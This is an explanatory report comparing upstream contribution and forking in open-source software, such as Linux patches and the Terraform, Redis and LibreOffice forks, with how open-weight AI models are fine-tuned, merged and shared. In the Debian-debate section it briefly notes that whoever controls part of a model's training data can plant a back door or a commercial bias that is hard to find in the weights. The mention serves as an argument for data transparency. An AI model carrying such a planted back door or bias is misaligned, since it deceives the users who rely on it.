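# Upstream contribution and forking: open-source software compared with open model weights

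## Patches, forks and model weights: what is being compared

Open-source software is software that anyone may use, read, change and share. Its users have long sent improvements back to the original project, or copied the whole project and developed it separately when they fell out with the people running it. Many AI developers now publish trained models for anyone to download and adapt, and people often describe these models in open-source terms. How closely the models resemble open-source software depends on what happens after people download them.

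Suppose a user finds that a program crashes on file names with accents in them. She changes four lines of its code and sends the change to the project, where a maintainer reads it, runs the tests and accepts it. The fix goes out to everyone in the next official release. Now suppose another user downloads a language model that writes poor Welsh. He trains it further on Welsh text and publishes the result on his own page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. People who find that page can use the improved model, but anyone who downloads the original gets the same model as before, and the developer may well build the next version without ever seeing his work.

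### Source code, patches and forks

Source code is the text that programmers write. For many programs, a compiler translates that text into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but a person can barely read. Programmers keep the source in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change to them. A patch is a small, readable set of changes to those files, offered for inclusion. On hosting sites such as GitHub, contributors offer a patch through a pull request, which other people can discuss and test. The steward is the company, foundation or person that decides what goes into the official version, including whether to accept a patch. The original project is upstream, and whatever people build from it is downstream.

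Trying out a change to open-source software takes few resources. In *What should open source AI mean?* (2025), by Brooks, Craven and colleagues, Jason Brooks of the software company Red Hat points out that anyone with a laptop can download the source code of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), apply a patch, compile the result and start the machine with it.

"Fork" has two meanings. A social fork is a public copy of a repository, often made to prepare a contribution to the original. A hard fork is a copy that people develop separately, often under a new name and steward, as when libav split from the video software FFmpeg. In *What is a fork, really, and how GitHub changed its meaning*, DeVault (2019) blames GitHub for the confusion, though he founded a competing site and so has some interest in doing so. Before GitHub added its fork button, he writes, the word meant a split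 in a project, and most contributors kept a copy on their own machine and emailed their patches. GitHub's fork count also includes copies that bots make to build up a reputation and copies that confused users make by mistake, so a high count is poor evidence of either contributions or hard forks.

"Upstream" is also a loose term. DeVault notes that hundreds of published copies of the Linux kernel exist, that work in many of them gradually flows into Linus Torvalds's copy, and that Linux distributions ship their own mixtures. DeVault considers each of these a valid Linux. They can stay related because a patch from one copy can usually be applied to another.

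### Weights and the ways to change them

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model does. Running the model also requires an architecture, which specifies how the weights combine with an input, and code that carries out the calculation.

Pretraining produces a model's weights. For a language model, the developer starts with random weights and has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

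Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a new and usually much smaller dataset, such as a few thousand medical questions with good answers. The result, called a fine-tune, normally has the same shape as the base model, but many or all of its weights are slightly different.

Training an adapter has a similar effect but takes fewer resources, because it leaves the original weights fixed and sets only a small number of added ones. In the common low-rank method, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (about 16.8 million numbers) gets a correction that is the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. The two thin tables hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many, so people can share the adapter as a small file for use with the base model.

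Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model of 7 billion weights from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, but usually reduces its quality somewhat.

Merging combines the weights of several models into one by arithmetic, with little or no further training. The simplest method averages the weights. Another subtracts the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's and adds the difference, called a task vector, to another model's weights. Anything made from an existing model in these ways is a derivative model.

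### Open weights and open-source AI

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model processes), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The definition does not cover how the weights were produced.

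The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit organisation that keeps the standard definition of open-source software, asks for more. Its Open Source AI Definition, which dates from October 2024, lists four freedoms: to use a system, study it, modify it and share it. To exercise them, people need what the OSI calls the preferred form for making modifications, and for a machine-learning system that form has three parts:

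- the parameters, such as weights;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The definition thus allows a developer to withhold some of the data. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the OSI explains that it wanted open-source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing records, and that requiring all the data would confine it to a tiny niche. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, most of them research models, passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an objection from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software. The Conservancy argues that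 an equivalent dataset is not the original one, so the definition does not let outsiders reproduce the process that built the system.

On 29 May 2026 the G7 digital ministers approved a finer scale with four tiers, which the Open Source Initiative (2026) helped to draft. All four tiers include the weights and the code for running them. The analyst firm RedMonk then sorted 40 prominent downloadable models into the tiers in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*.

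| Tier | Licence | Training code | Training data | Models in RedMonk's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Published | Published in full | 0 |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Published | Published, or described in detail where sharing is impossible | 0 |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Not required | Not required | 20 |
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use | Not required | Not required | 20 |

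RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia, which are fully open models with public data, code and weights, because it did not think they were competitive. The empty rows therefore describe the models that companies are likely to consider. Meta's Llama models belong in the bottom row because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, they carry restrictive licence conditions and come without training code. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026) observes that "open weight" in everyday use covers any publicly released model regardless of licence, so the term includes both of the lower rows.

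None of this vocabulary is fully settled. In November 2026 the OSI reported on the first of its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a series of meetings about the future of its definition of open source AI.

### Compiled program or preferred form?

The definitions reflect a disagreement about what weights are. Some people compare weights to a binary whose author has withheld the source code. Others argue that weights serve as source code because people edit them directly.

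In the spring of 2025, Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a free operating system, debated at length whether its main archive should exclude models that lack their original training data or program. *General Resolution* (2025) records a proposal to exclude them, which its proposer later withdrew. The debate produced good arguments on both sides.

Pappacoda (2025), in *why you cannot apt install an llm yet*, presents the compiled-program view by matching source code with training data, the compiler with the neural network, and the program with the model. Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, says that the training data is the source code because it is how the model gets programmed. A long message in the Debian thread *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025) makes a more careful case (DFSG stands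 for the Debian Free Software Guidelines). Its author grants that weights are enough for some modifications, but argues that source code also lets people see how the thing was made and check it for tampering. Someone who controls a small part of the training data can plant a back door in a model, and a company could train in a bias towards its own products. Either would be hard to find in the data and much harder to find in the weights alone, which would require reverse engineering.

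Some changes also require the training data. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, Marcus gives the example of a developer who suspects that a model would be safer if it had been trained without anything from Reddit. The developer cannot test this with open weights alone. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes experiments of this general kind with OLMo, in which researchers injected new information into the training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it.

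The opposing camp bases its argument on the term "preferred form", which comes from the GNU General Public License, a widely used free-software licence. The term refers to what people would choose to edit when modifying the work. Chris Wright, the chief technology officer of Red Hat, argues that most current community improvements adjust the weights and never touch the original training data. Any single item of that data has only a tenuous connection to the model's eventual behaviour, so editing it is an awkward way to change the model. Red Hat sells products built around such models, so it benefits from a less demanding standard. In the Debian thread, Mahinovs (2025) asks whether training data can still count as the preferred form if using it takes 100,000 top-end Nvidia processors running for a month.

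The strongest objection to comparing weights with binaries comes from a reader's comment under LWN's *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* (2025). The commenter argues that a binary is good only for running, while weights can also be used to make new models. This slightly overstates the difference, since people do sometimes patch binaries, but they don't routinely improve a program by training its binary on more examples.

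Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist who took part in the thread, offers an answer that seems right. Zacchiroli (2025) suggests that a model may be the first kind of artefact with several "source codes", which different users prefer for different purposes. He expects most modifications of large models to start from the weights. The most general modifications still need the full training data and the code that processed it, even though few people (and not Debian) could afford the retraining. On this account, downstream users of an open-weight release can make any change that fine-tuning can achieve, but they depend on the developer for earlier choices, such as what data to collect and what to filter out. Publishing the data would remove one obstacle to changing those choices, but not the cost of retraining.

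### Collective improvement and accountability

Tiers and definitions describe what a developer releases. They mostly leave out what users contribute back and what users can do when the developer behaves badly. Two tests address those questions for both software and models.

Collective improvement means that outsiders' changes reach a shared version that everyone then gets. The fix for accented file names counts. The Welsh fine-tune does not, however good it is, unless somebody brings the improvement into a version that other users share. A thousand such fine-tunes, each published on its own page, would show that a model is useful to build on, but not that it is being collectively improved.

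A steward is accountable to users if they can correct it, replace it, or credibly threaten to leave. Correction might mean persuading the steward to repair a fault or repairing it downstream. Replacement requires a hard fork, with people to maintain it and the means to produce new versions. A steward that expects users to leave may give way before they do. In software, a common trigger for these responses is relicensing, when a steward changes the licence on future versions, usually to restrict commercial rivals.

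The OSI appeals to both upstream contribution and forking. The preamble to its definition lists collaborative improvement among the benefits of open source, and its answers to questions describe open source as the ability to "meaningfully fork" a system. But the definition covers only what the developer releases, so a developer could publish every file and satisfy every clause while refusing all contributions.

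Software often fails these tests too. An open-source licence gives nobody the right to have a patch accepted. The developers of SQLite, one of the world's most widely used databases, let anyone copy their code but do not generally take patches from the public. The developers of many forks never send anything back. In many projects a single company writes most of the code, and users who have the legal right to fork it may lack the programmers to maintain a fork. Licences do not usually require people to contribute, either. OpenMDW 1.1, a licence for models that the Linux Foundation released in May 2026, does not require users to publish modifications or send them back, as TechTarget notes, and neither do the MIT and Apache licences that much open-source software uses. Open weights should therefore be compared with software projects as people actually run them, including abandoned forks and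 projects that depend on one company.

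## How a software patch reaches the official version

The Linux kernel is a demanding case of collective improvement because so many people change it at once. Version 7.0 came out on 12 April 2026, nine weeks after the previous version. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, counted 14,251 commits from 2,362 developers. A commit is a recorded change with an author and a description, and in the kernel it usually holds a single patch. The commits that went into this one official version averaged about 226 a day, far more than any one person could review.

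### One fix, from edit to update

Suppose a user keeps a computer in an unheated shed. When the temperature falls to −1 °C, the computer reports 255 °C and shuts down to prevent heat damage. The fault is in a driver, the part of the kernel that operates a particular device. This driver treats the sensor's reading as a number that can't be negative.

She copies the kernel's repository to her own machine, which requires nobody's permission, finds the faulty line and changes one letter. Git, the program that kernel developers use to keep track of changes, compares her version with the original and prints the difference:

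```
 static int read_celsius(struct device *dev)
 {
-    u8 reading = read_register(dev, TEMP);
+    s8 reading = read_register(dev, TEMP);
     return reading;
 }
```

The minus sign marks the line she removed, and the plus sign marks its replacement. A `u8` holds a number from 0 to 255, while an `s8` holds −128 to 127. A programmer who has never seen this driver can tell within seconds what the patch does and check it against the sensor's manual.

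Most real patches are longer than this, but still small. Corbet's totals for 7.0 work out to an average of about 57 changed lines per commit, and a few very large contributions raise that average. One developer's work on the driver for AMD graphics chips made up 8.4% of all the changed lines. The kernel has about 19 million lines of C, its main programming language, according to an LWN editor's count in the comments under Corbet's *Development statistics for 6.19* (2026), but a reviewer can ignore nearly all of that code.

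The user then writes a short explanation and adds a "Signed-off-by" line with her name, which certifies that she has the right to contribute the code. If the sensor malfunctions two years later, a developer can look up which commit last changed the relevant code, who wrote it, who accepted it and what it was meant to fix. The developer can often reverse that one commit without undoing later changes.

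She emails the patch to the people who maintain the sensor drivers. Automated systems compile the patched kernel for different kinds of computer and run tests on it. Her fix is easy to test, because anyone with the sensor and a freezer can compare the readings with and without the patch. Many driver faults appear only on specific hardware, so the project also relies on testing by volunteers and companies that own that hardware. In version 7.0, 9.4% of commits carried a "Tested-by" tag naming someone who had tried the change, and 54% carried a "Reviewed-by" tag. Some checking goes unrecorded, because the maintainer who accepts a patch doesn't need to add either tag.

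Reviewers often send a patch back. Someone might point out that a second sensor uses the same driver and measures up to 200 °C, so its readings need the unsigned type. The user would then write a second version that distinguishes between the two sensors.

Once satisfied, the maintainer applies the patch to his copy of the kernel and adds his sign-off. Patches from different maintainers come together in linux-next, a copy of the kernel in which developers look for clashes before the official merge. When Corbet wrote about 7.0, linux-next already held well over 12,000 commits for the next version. Torvalds brings the maintainers' patches into the official kernel during a short merge window after each release, and several weeks of test versions follow.

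Combining thousands of patches is practical because most are independent. The sensor fix changes one line in one driver, and a file-system patch changes different files, so Git can combine the two automatically. If two patches change the same lines, a person has to reconcile them. Patches can also conflict even when they change different lines, for instance when one renames a function that the other uses. Building the combined version exposes many of these conflicts.

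The fix goes out in the next release, and Linux distributions include it in their ordinary updates, so it reaches even people who never knew about the fault. Developers can also copy a small fix into older versions that people still run. LWN's *Brief items* lists updates to five older kernel series, all released on 19 October 2025.

### Who writes the kernel

Most people who send these patches do so as part of their jobs. Corbet traced the commits in version 7.0 to 225 known employers.

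| Employer | Commits in 7.0 | Share of commits | Share of changed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 1,540 | 10.8% | 6.2% |
| Google | 1,075 | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| AMD | 943 | 6.6% | 17.2% |
| Red Hat | 922 | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| Qualcomm | 795 | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| Meta | 424 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| No employer | 598 | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Unknown | 1,666 | 11.7% | 8.6% |

The five largest corporate contributors wrote 37% of the commits, and none wrote more than 11%. Known volunteers wrote about 4%, though some of the unknown group were probably volunteers too. In its first study of kernel development, the Linux Foundation described the kernel as a common resource built by companies that compete fiercely elsewhere. That study covered releases up to 2.6.24, when each version had nearly 1,000 developers from more than 100 companies.

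Authority to accept patches is also spread across companies, but not in proportion to the changes their employees write. In version 6.19, released in February 2026, Meta's employees wrote 2.6% of the changes but supplied 11.8% of the sign-offs that maintainers add to other people's patches. This was the largest share of any employer, because Meta employs several busy maintainers. Google followed with 9.9%, Intel with 9.5% and Arm with 8.9%.

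Many contributors don't stay. Corbet tracked the 5,424 people whose first patch went into one of the 5.x kernels, released between 2019 and 2022. About 36% contributed to only one release, while 32% contributed to at least four. Those who left still helped, since a driver fix keeps working after its author leaves, as long as someone else maintains the driver.

### The cost of keeping a patch private

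Intel and AMD benefit when Linux runs well on their chips. They could apply their changes privately, but they share them with everyone, including rivals, largely because private patches take a lot of work to maintain.

A patch describes a change to a particular version of the code. When the next version comes out, the owner of a private patch has to apply it again, and the surrounding lines may have moved or disappeared. Even if the patch applies cleanly, the code may fail to compile or behave wrongly. Version 7.0 included a new way of requesting memory inside the kernel, and its author, Kees Cook, changed thousands of places in the official code to use it. Developers with code in the official version didn't have to make those changes themselves, but anyone whose private patch touched one of those places had to resolve the conflict.

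A hypothetical company's router needs a 300-line change to the kernel. All the figures in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how the amount of work changes over time. The company adopts five new kernel versions a year, and an engineer spends two days each time reapplying, repairing and testing the patch, which adds up to ten days a year. Getting the patch accepted would take a one-time effort of fifteen days to tidy it up, answer reviewers and send revised versions. After that, the company would spend one day a year answering questions about it.

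| Total engineer-days | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the patch private | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Get it accepted | 16 | 17 | 20 |

More generally, if getting a patch accepted takes *A* days of work, each of *n* yearly versions requires *c* days, and an accepted patch requires *m* days a year, the company breaks even after *A* / (*nc* − *m*) years. Here that is 15 / (10 − 1), or about 20 months.

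The break-even time depends heavily on how often the company updates to the official version. If it updates only once a year and spends three days doing so, breaking even takes seven and a half years, by which time the router may be off the market. A company that ships a device and never updates its kernel saves nothing by contributing. If there is an even chance that the maintainers will reject the patch, the company still spends the fifteen days but expects only half the savings, so breaking even takes 40 months.

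The sum also leaves out the value of secrecy. Intel loses almost nothing by publishing a driver for its own chip, because the driver is of little use to AMD. But a company might reasonably hesitate to publish a change that makes every data centre cheaper to run, since it would help competitors just as much. This fits Corbet's observation that hardware makers write a large share of the kernel's changes.

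### Changes that never come back

Linux has unusually many users who need to keep up with new versions. Contribution is much less consistent across GitHub. Fung and colleagues studied nine popular JavaScript projects and found that only 14% of their active forks had any change merged into the original. *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2020) cites that figure along with later, larger studies, which found that around half of GitHub forks never return any code.

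Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2019) made the most detailed of these measurements in *What the Fork*. They interviewed 15 maintainers and fork owners, then analysed 1,131 GitHub projects. For each project, they sampled up to 100 social forks that were more than 30 days old and contained at least one change of their own, which excluded the untouched copies that inflate GitHub's fork counts. They then traced each change through the histories of the fork and the original project to see whether anyone had offered it to the original or merged it there.

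The share of forks that tried to contribute ranged from almost none in some projects to almost all in others. The sample probably overstates how often forks on GitHub contribute, because it included only projects with at least one pull request from an outsider. Most projects accepted most of the pull requests they received, so refusal by maintainers explains only part of why changes don't reach the official version; many changes are never submitted as pull requests.

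One developer who had extended Marlin, the control software for many 3D printers, told Zhou and colleagues that he kept significant extensions to himself because fitting them into Marlin took too much effort. Marlin's code is tangled, so adding a feature tends to require changes in many places. Developers built a rival project, Smoothieware, from separate modules partly to avoid this problem. One person who knew both projects said that Smoothieware's contributors sent smaller and more coherent changes, but another contributor complained that the modular design ruled out some changes.

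Lost changes also lead to repeated work. Marlin fixed one bug two years after its hard fork Ultimaker had fixed it. Developers told the researchers that they wanted features from other people's forks, but there were too many to keep track of. Duplicate pull requests are a smaller problem, averaging 3.4% across projects and reaching 51% in the worst case. *What the Fork* is inconsistent about whether that is a share of all closed requests or only of rejected ones.

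Among the practices the researchers examined, coordination had the clearest link with contribution. They measured it by the share of outsiders' pull requests that referred to an entry in the project's public list of bugs and proposals. Forks of a project where all of these pull requests did so had about six times the odds of contributing as forks of a project where none did. Few projects differ by that much, and a more typical gap of 13 percentage points goes with odds about a quarter higher. Modular code had a weaker link with attempts to contribute, but a clearer one with acceptance. These are correlations, and a capable team might well write tidy code and attract contributors for other reasons.

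A project can depend on outsiders for most of its development even when most of its forks send back nothing. Most Marlin forks are inactive, and people use many of them only to store settings that only their own printers need. Yet an earlier study that Zhou and colleagues cite found that more than half of Marlin's commits came from forks.

### AI-written patches and closed doors

The patch cycle relied on a decent patch taking longer to write than to read, which gave maintainers time to look at whatever arrived. For many projects, AI coding tools have made patches quicker to write than to read, and in 2026 some of those projects stopped accepting patches from the public.

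The company tldraw makes software for building online whiteboards and publishes the code under its own licence. In January, its founder announced in *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026) that the project would start automatically closing outsiders' pull requests because of an influx of poor AI-written ones. Ruiz does not object to AI-written code as such, and uses AI tools to write his own. According to its project page, tldraw was still not accepting contributions in July, though it welcomed bug reports and feature requests.

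Ladybird, a new web browser, went further. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) announced on 5 June that only maintainers would introduce code from then on. He cited the approaching first test release and the need for a clearer security model and a smaller group of people responsible for the code. The Stack reports that the project also blamed AI for eroding trust in public contributions, and that Kling ruled out sending patches by email or through forks instead. Ladybird had more than 3,000 forks at the time. Their owners can still change their own copies, but their ideas can now reach the official browser only if a maintainer takes them up.

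OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its open-source coding agent, on 27 January. codenote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* quotes the new rule, "We no longer accept unsolicited pull requests," and says people now contribute by invitation. In February GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) announced settings that let any project restrict pull requests to chosen collaborators or switch them off.

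Other projects accept AI-assisted contributions under certain conditions. The *AI Contribution Policy* of typescript-eslint, a tool that checks code for likely mistakes, says the project's developers cannot and will not try to ban AI. It asks contributors to review AI output and submit only work that they understand well enough to discuss. The Linux kernel's developers ask contributors to disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag, and only a human may sign off a patch, according to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*.

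Only 31 commits in version 7.0 had that tag, though Corbet thinks many contributors leave it off. By version 7.2, in August, about 5% of commits had it, according to an LWN count reported by OMG! Ubuntu (2026). Version 7.3 followed in October with a record 18,765 commits from a record 3,021 developers (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Of those developers, 807 were first-time contributors, compared with 489 in version 7.0.

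The pressure falls on a small number of people. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the kernel's networking code, signed off 991 of other people's patches in version 6.19, more than anyone else and about 14 a day. For version 7.3, he estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 networking patches for new development looked like low-priority AI-driven fixes and tidying. He described the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed", even with several leading AI models helping them review. Some AI-driven work is clearly valuable. In November, Torvalds credited AI fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

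A maintainer with a good coding agent may now get more from a clear bug report than from a stranger's patch. Latent Space describes projects, including tldraw, whose maintainers refuse outside pull requests and have their own agents write the changes. Users' discoveries can still improve the shared version, but the maintainers decide which reports to act on, and users can no longer offer a finished fix.

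Agents could also weaken the motive for contributing. If an agent cut the work of reapplying the router company's patch from two days per version to half a day, while getting the patch accepted still took fifteen days of work, the company would need ten years to break even instead of 20 months. Agents may also speed up preparing a patch for acceptance, but the company would still have to wait for an overworked maintainer to read it.

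## How forks restrain a project's steward, and when they do not

Users who can't persuade a steward to change course can start a hard fork, but few do, because it takes a lot of work. The right to fork can still matter in projects that nobody forks.

### What it takes to leave

In practice, a steward can't withdraw an open-source licence from a version it has already released, so anyone may still copy that version and build on it after the project is relicensed. In August 2023, HashiCorp restricted the licence of Terraform, its tool for setting up servers and networks from written instructions. Spacelift's *Terraform License Change (BUSL/BSL)* explains that version 1.5.7 was the last under the old licence and stays under it permanently.

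Not every steward can relicense a project. A company that owns the copyright in all of a project's code can publish the next version on any terms, and many companies ask contributors to sign agreements that give them this power. The Linux kernel has no such agreement. Thousands of people and companies hold copyright in parts of it, and a new licence would need their consent. Some permissive licences, such as the BSD licence, let anyone publish later versions on stricter terms, even without a contributor agreement.

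Copying the code takes seconds, but open-source licences generally leave the project's name with the steward, so a fork needs a new name, and users have to find out about it. The fork also needs a website, machines for testing, and someone to deal with reports of security flaws. Some programs depend on a service the steward runs. Terraform, for example, fetches its plug-ins for cloud providers from HashiCorp's online registry, so the developers of its fork, OpenTofu, built their own.

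The fork's developers must also understand the code well enough to maintain it for years. If they lose interest after six months, the users who switched to the fork will be running software that nobody repairs.

Finally, users must be able to switch easily. Switching to a fork is usually easier than switching to an ordinary competitor, because a fork starts out almost identical to the original and works with the same files and add-ons. Spacelift reports that most Terraform configurations still run unchanged on OpenTofu three years after the split, but it advises teams to move one part of their system first as a test, since the two programs are diverging.

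### Why the threat can be enough

*The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) quotes the software researcher David Wheeler, who compares a fork to a parliamentary vote of no confidence or a strike. The comparison with a strike is good because a fork also hurts both sides. The people who leave have to maintain a whole project, and the steward loses users and perhaps contributors. Both may do better by reaching an agreement first.

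A steward considering a stricter licence has to weigh the expected gain against what it could lose to a fork. Suppose a company thinks the new licence would bring in an extra $10 million a year, while a successful fork would cost it $30 million a year. The change is worth making only if the company puts the chance of a successful fork below one in three. Users can try to raise that estimate by publicly lining up programmers and money before they leave. But the loss depends on who would leave. If the fork would attract mainly rivals who never paid the company anything, the company may change the licence even if it is certain a fork will succeed.

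Successful deterrence is hard to observe, because the steward behaves well and no fork appears. The best direct evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who interviewed 18 developers for their 2020 study of hard forks. Several said they tried to avoid being forked by running their projects openly, answering people quickly and accepting feature requests. One maintainer described handling reports promptly and trying in good faith to include outsiders' changes. These are a few people's accounts of their own conduct, but they describe the expected effect.

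More than half of the interviewees said they had made their copy to contribute to the original, and developed it separately only after running into obstacles. Some had their pull requests rejected as outside the project's scope. One heard nothing for two months, by which time other people had become interested in his version. A maintainer who ignores patches may therefore create a rival project that nobody planned.

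Forks can change a steward's conduct even when they don't last. The GNU project maintains glibc, a library of basic functions that most Linux programs use. When developers split off their own version, the glibc maintainers improved theirs to win users back, and the fork died. The io.js fork of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, merged back into the original after the two sides resolved their dispute. Judged only by survival, both forks failed, but the people who started them got much of what they wanted.

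Sometimes a fork replaces the original project. In 2004 XFree86, which made the software for displaying windows on many Linux desktops, adopted a licence incompatible with the GNU General Public License. Most of its developers and users quickly moved to a fork called X.Org, and XFree86's core team disbanded soon afterwards.

### LibreOffice and its new steward

In January 2010 Oracle bought Sun Microsystems and with it OpenOffice.org, a free office suite. Many of the suite's outside developers already thought Sun controlled the project too tightly, and they distrusted Oracle's plans. That September a group of them set up The Document Foundation and launched a fork, LibreOffice. They invited Oracle to join and to donate the OpenOffice.org name, but Oracle did neither. The main Linux distributions soon switched to LibreOffice. In 2011 Oracle gave OpenOffice.org to the Apache Software Foundation,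 where little development followed.

The LibreOffice fork clearly succeeded in replacing an unpopular steward. Foster groups it with two other well-known forks, the database MariaDB and the file-sharing program Nextcloud, whose founders had also worked on the original projects. LibreOffice's developers already knew the code, and its users could open the same documents as before.

The new steward has since had a serious dispute with its own contributors. Anyone can contribute to LibreOffice, but only members of the foundation, who must renew every year, can vote for its board. In January 2025 it emerged that the membership committee had declined to renew the memberships of three active contributors. The next board election was due around the end of that year, but the committee never started it, and the board's term ran out in February 2026.

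By then the board had passed new bylaws requiring members to resign if their employer was involved in a legal claim with the foundation. Around the beginning of April, the foundation removed about 30 people connected with Collabora, which sells products based on LibreOffice. Under the bylaws they can't reapply for at least three years. *Digging into drama at The Document Foundation* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that Collabora employees had written 43% of LibreOffice's patches over the previous year, and the foundation's eight staff developers 37%.

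The foundation says it had to act to keep its non-profit status. Its lawyers objected to contracts that earlier boards had awarded to companies with representatives on the board, and to agreements that let companies use the LibreOffice name in app stores for free. The foundation has not published the audits it cites. Michael Meeks of Collabora says the latest audit contains no confirmed misuse of funds. Thorsten Behrens, who headed one of those companies and now works for Collabora, calls the expulsions a power grab by an unpopular board before an election. Brockmeier thinks the foundation had real legal problems, but doubts it needed to exclude everyone connected with Collabora.

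Collabora responded by starting to leave. In *TDF ejects its core developers*, it announced a new, smaller office suite and separate hosting for its own branch of the code. It said it would still contribute to LibreOffice where that made sense, but saw little reason to invest heavily in a project whose governance excluded it. The company compared its position to that of fifteen years earlier.

The balance of work has shifted since then. *State of the Project* (Vignoli, 2026) attributes 41% of LibreOffice's commits between October 2025 and September 2026 to foundation staff, 37% to companies and 22% to volunteers. Seven companies share that 37%, so Collabora's share must have fallen well below 43%, even though the two twelve-month periods overlap by about half. Part of the change comes from the foundation hiring more programmers.

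LibreOffice's founders left Oracle, a steward they couldn't vote out, and gave their new project's contributors a vote. That vote failed to protect Collabora's developers, the largest group of contributors, when the foundation's board turned against them. They could still fork LibreOffice under the same licence that had allowed its founders to leave Oracle.

### Four companies restrict their licences

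Many recent disputes have been about money from cloud computing. A company develops a program, gives it away and makes money by running it for customers who don't want to run it themselves. Then Amazon or another large cloud provider offers the same service using the same code. The company's investors want better returns, so it adopts a licence that prevents others from selling a competing service.

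MongoDB, which makes a widely used database, started the trend in 2018 with the Server Side Public License. The licence requires anyone who sells the program as a service to publish the source code of nearly everything they use to run that service, which no large cloud provider wants to do. The Open Source Initiative does not recognise it as an open-source licence. Yet nobody forked MongoDB, as Foster (2026) notes in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*. Amazon instead launched its own database, designed to work with programs written for MongoDB. Ordinary users could still run MongoDB for their own purposes, so most probably had little reason to maintain a fork of such a large program.

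Usually, no sustained fork follows. By late 2024 Foster had counted about 18 projects that companies had relicensed in this way since 2018, but only five had sustained forks. All five had been relicensed by Elastic, HashiCorp or Redis. She studied the best-known fork of each company's software.

| | Elasticsearch | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company restricts licence | February 2021 | August 2023 | March 2024 |
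| Fork | OpenSearch | OpenTofu | Valkey |
| Who started the fork | Amazon | A group of users, mostly companies | Existing contributors |
| Regular outside contributors in the year before | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Their share of commits | 1% | 1% | 54% |
| Regular outside contributors afterwards | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Company adds an open licence | August 2024 | Has not | May 2025 |

A regular contributor here is someone with at least ten commits to Elasticsearch, or at least five to Terraform or Redis. The "afterwards" row covers one year for Elasticsearch and Terraform and six months for Redis.

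**Terraform and OpenTofu.** HashiCorp moved Terraform to the Business Source License on 10 August 2023. People can still read the code, change it, and run it for their own business, but they can't sell a service that competes with HashiCorp's paid products. Each version becomes open source four years after its release.

Five days later, a group of users published a manifesto that asked HashiCorp to reverse the decision and threatened a fork if it didn't. More than 100 companies signed. HashiCorp refused, and on 25 August the group announced its fork, OpenTofu, which soon joined the Linux Foundation. The first stable version came out in January 2024, five months after the licence change. In April, HashiCorp accused OpenTofu's developers of copying code from a restricted version of Terraform. They replied that the code came from an older, open version.

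In OpenTofu's first year, 31 people from 11 organisations each made at least five commits. None of them had contributed to Terraform before, so they had to learn the code as they worked. Three companies, Spacelift, env0 and Scalr, supplied about 80% of the added lines. All three sell products for managing Terraform, so they had a reason to pay for an alternative. OpenTofu has since gained some features that Terraform lacked, including encryption of the file that records what the program has built.

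None of this has changed Terraform's licence. IBM kept the same terms after buying HashiCorp for $6.4 billion in February 2025, and version 1.16 came out under them in August 2026. Most users run Terraform on their own systems, which the licence permits, so they were under no pressure to switch.

Foster concludes that the licence change had no substantial effect on Terraform's contributors, because HashiCorp's employees wrote nearly everything both before and after it. The change may still have reduced occasional contributions. In Foster's figures, people who made fewer than five commits each, a group that includes some HashiCorp employees, made roughly 200 commits in the year before and 140 in the year after, even though total commits rose by half. Spacelift found a similar drop in the share of pull requests opened by outsiders, from 21% in the month before the announcement to about 9% in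 August and September. Spacelift is a founding member of OpenTofu and therefore not a neutral source, but its findings are consistent with Foster's figures.

**Redis and Valkey.** Redis is a database that keeps data in a computer's memory for fast retrieval. In 2018 the company that owns it promised to keep it under the BSD licence. On 20 March 2024 the company switched to two restrictive licences, saying that cloud providers were profiting from its work while it struggled to support the business.

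The people best placed to fork Redis were already working on it. Over the previous year, twelve regular contributors from outside the company had made 319 commits, nearly twice as many as the company's own six regular contributors. The employees had added more lines of code, but much of that came from a few very large changes. The outside contributors worked for companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson. Within eight days they had launched Valkey under the Linux Foundation, with public support from their employers. A few finished work they had already started on Redis, but none contributed regularly to it in the next six months.

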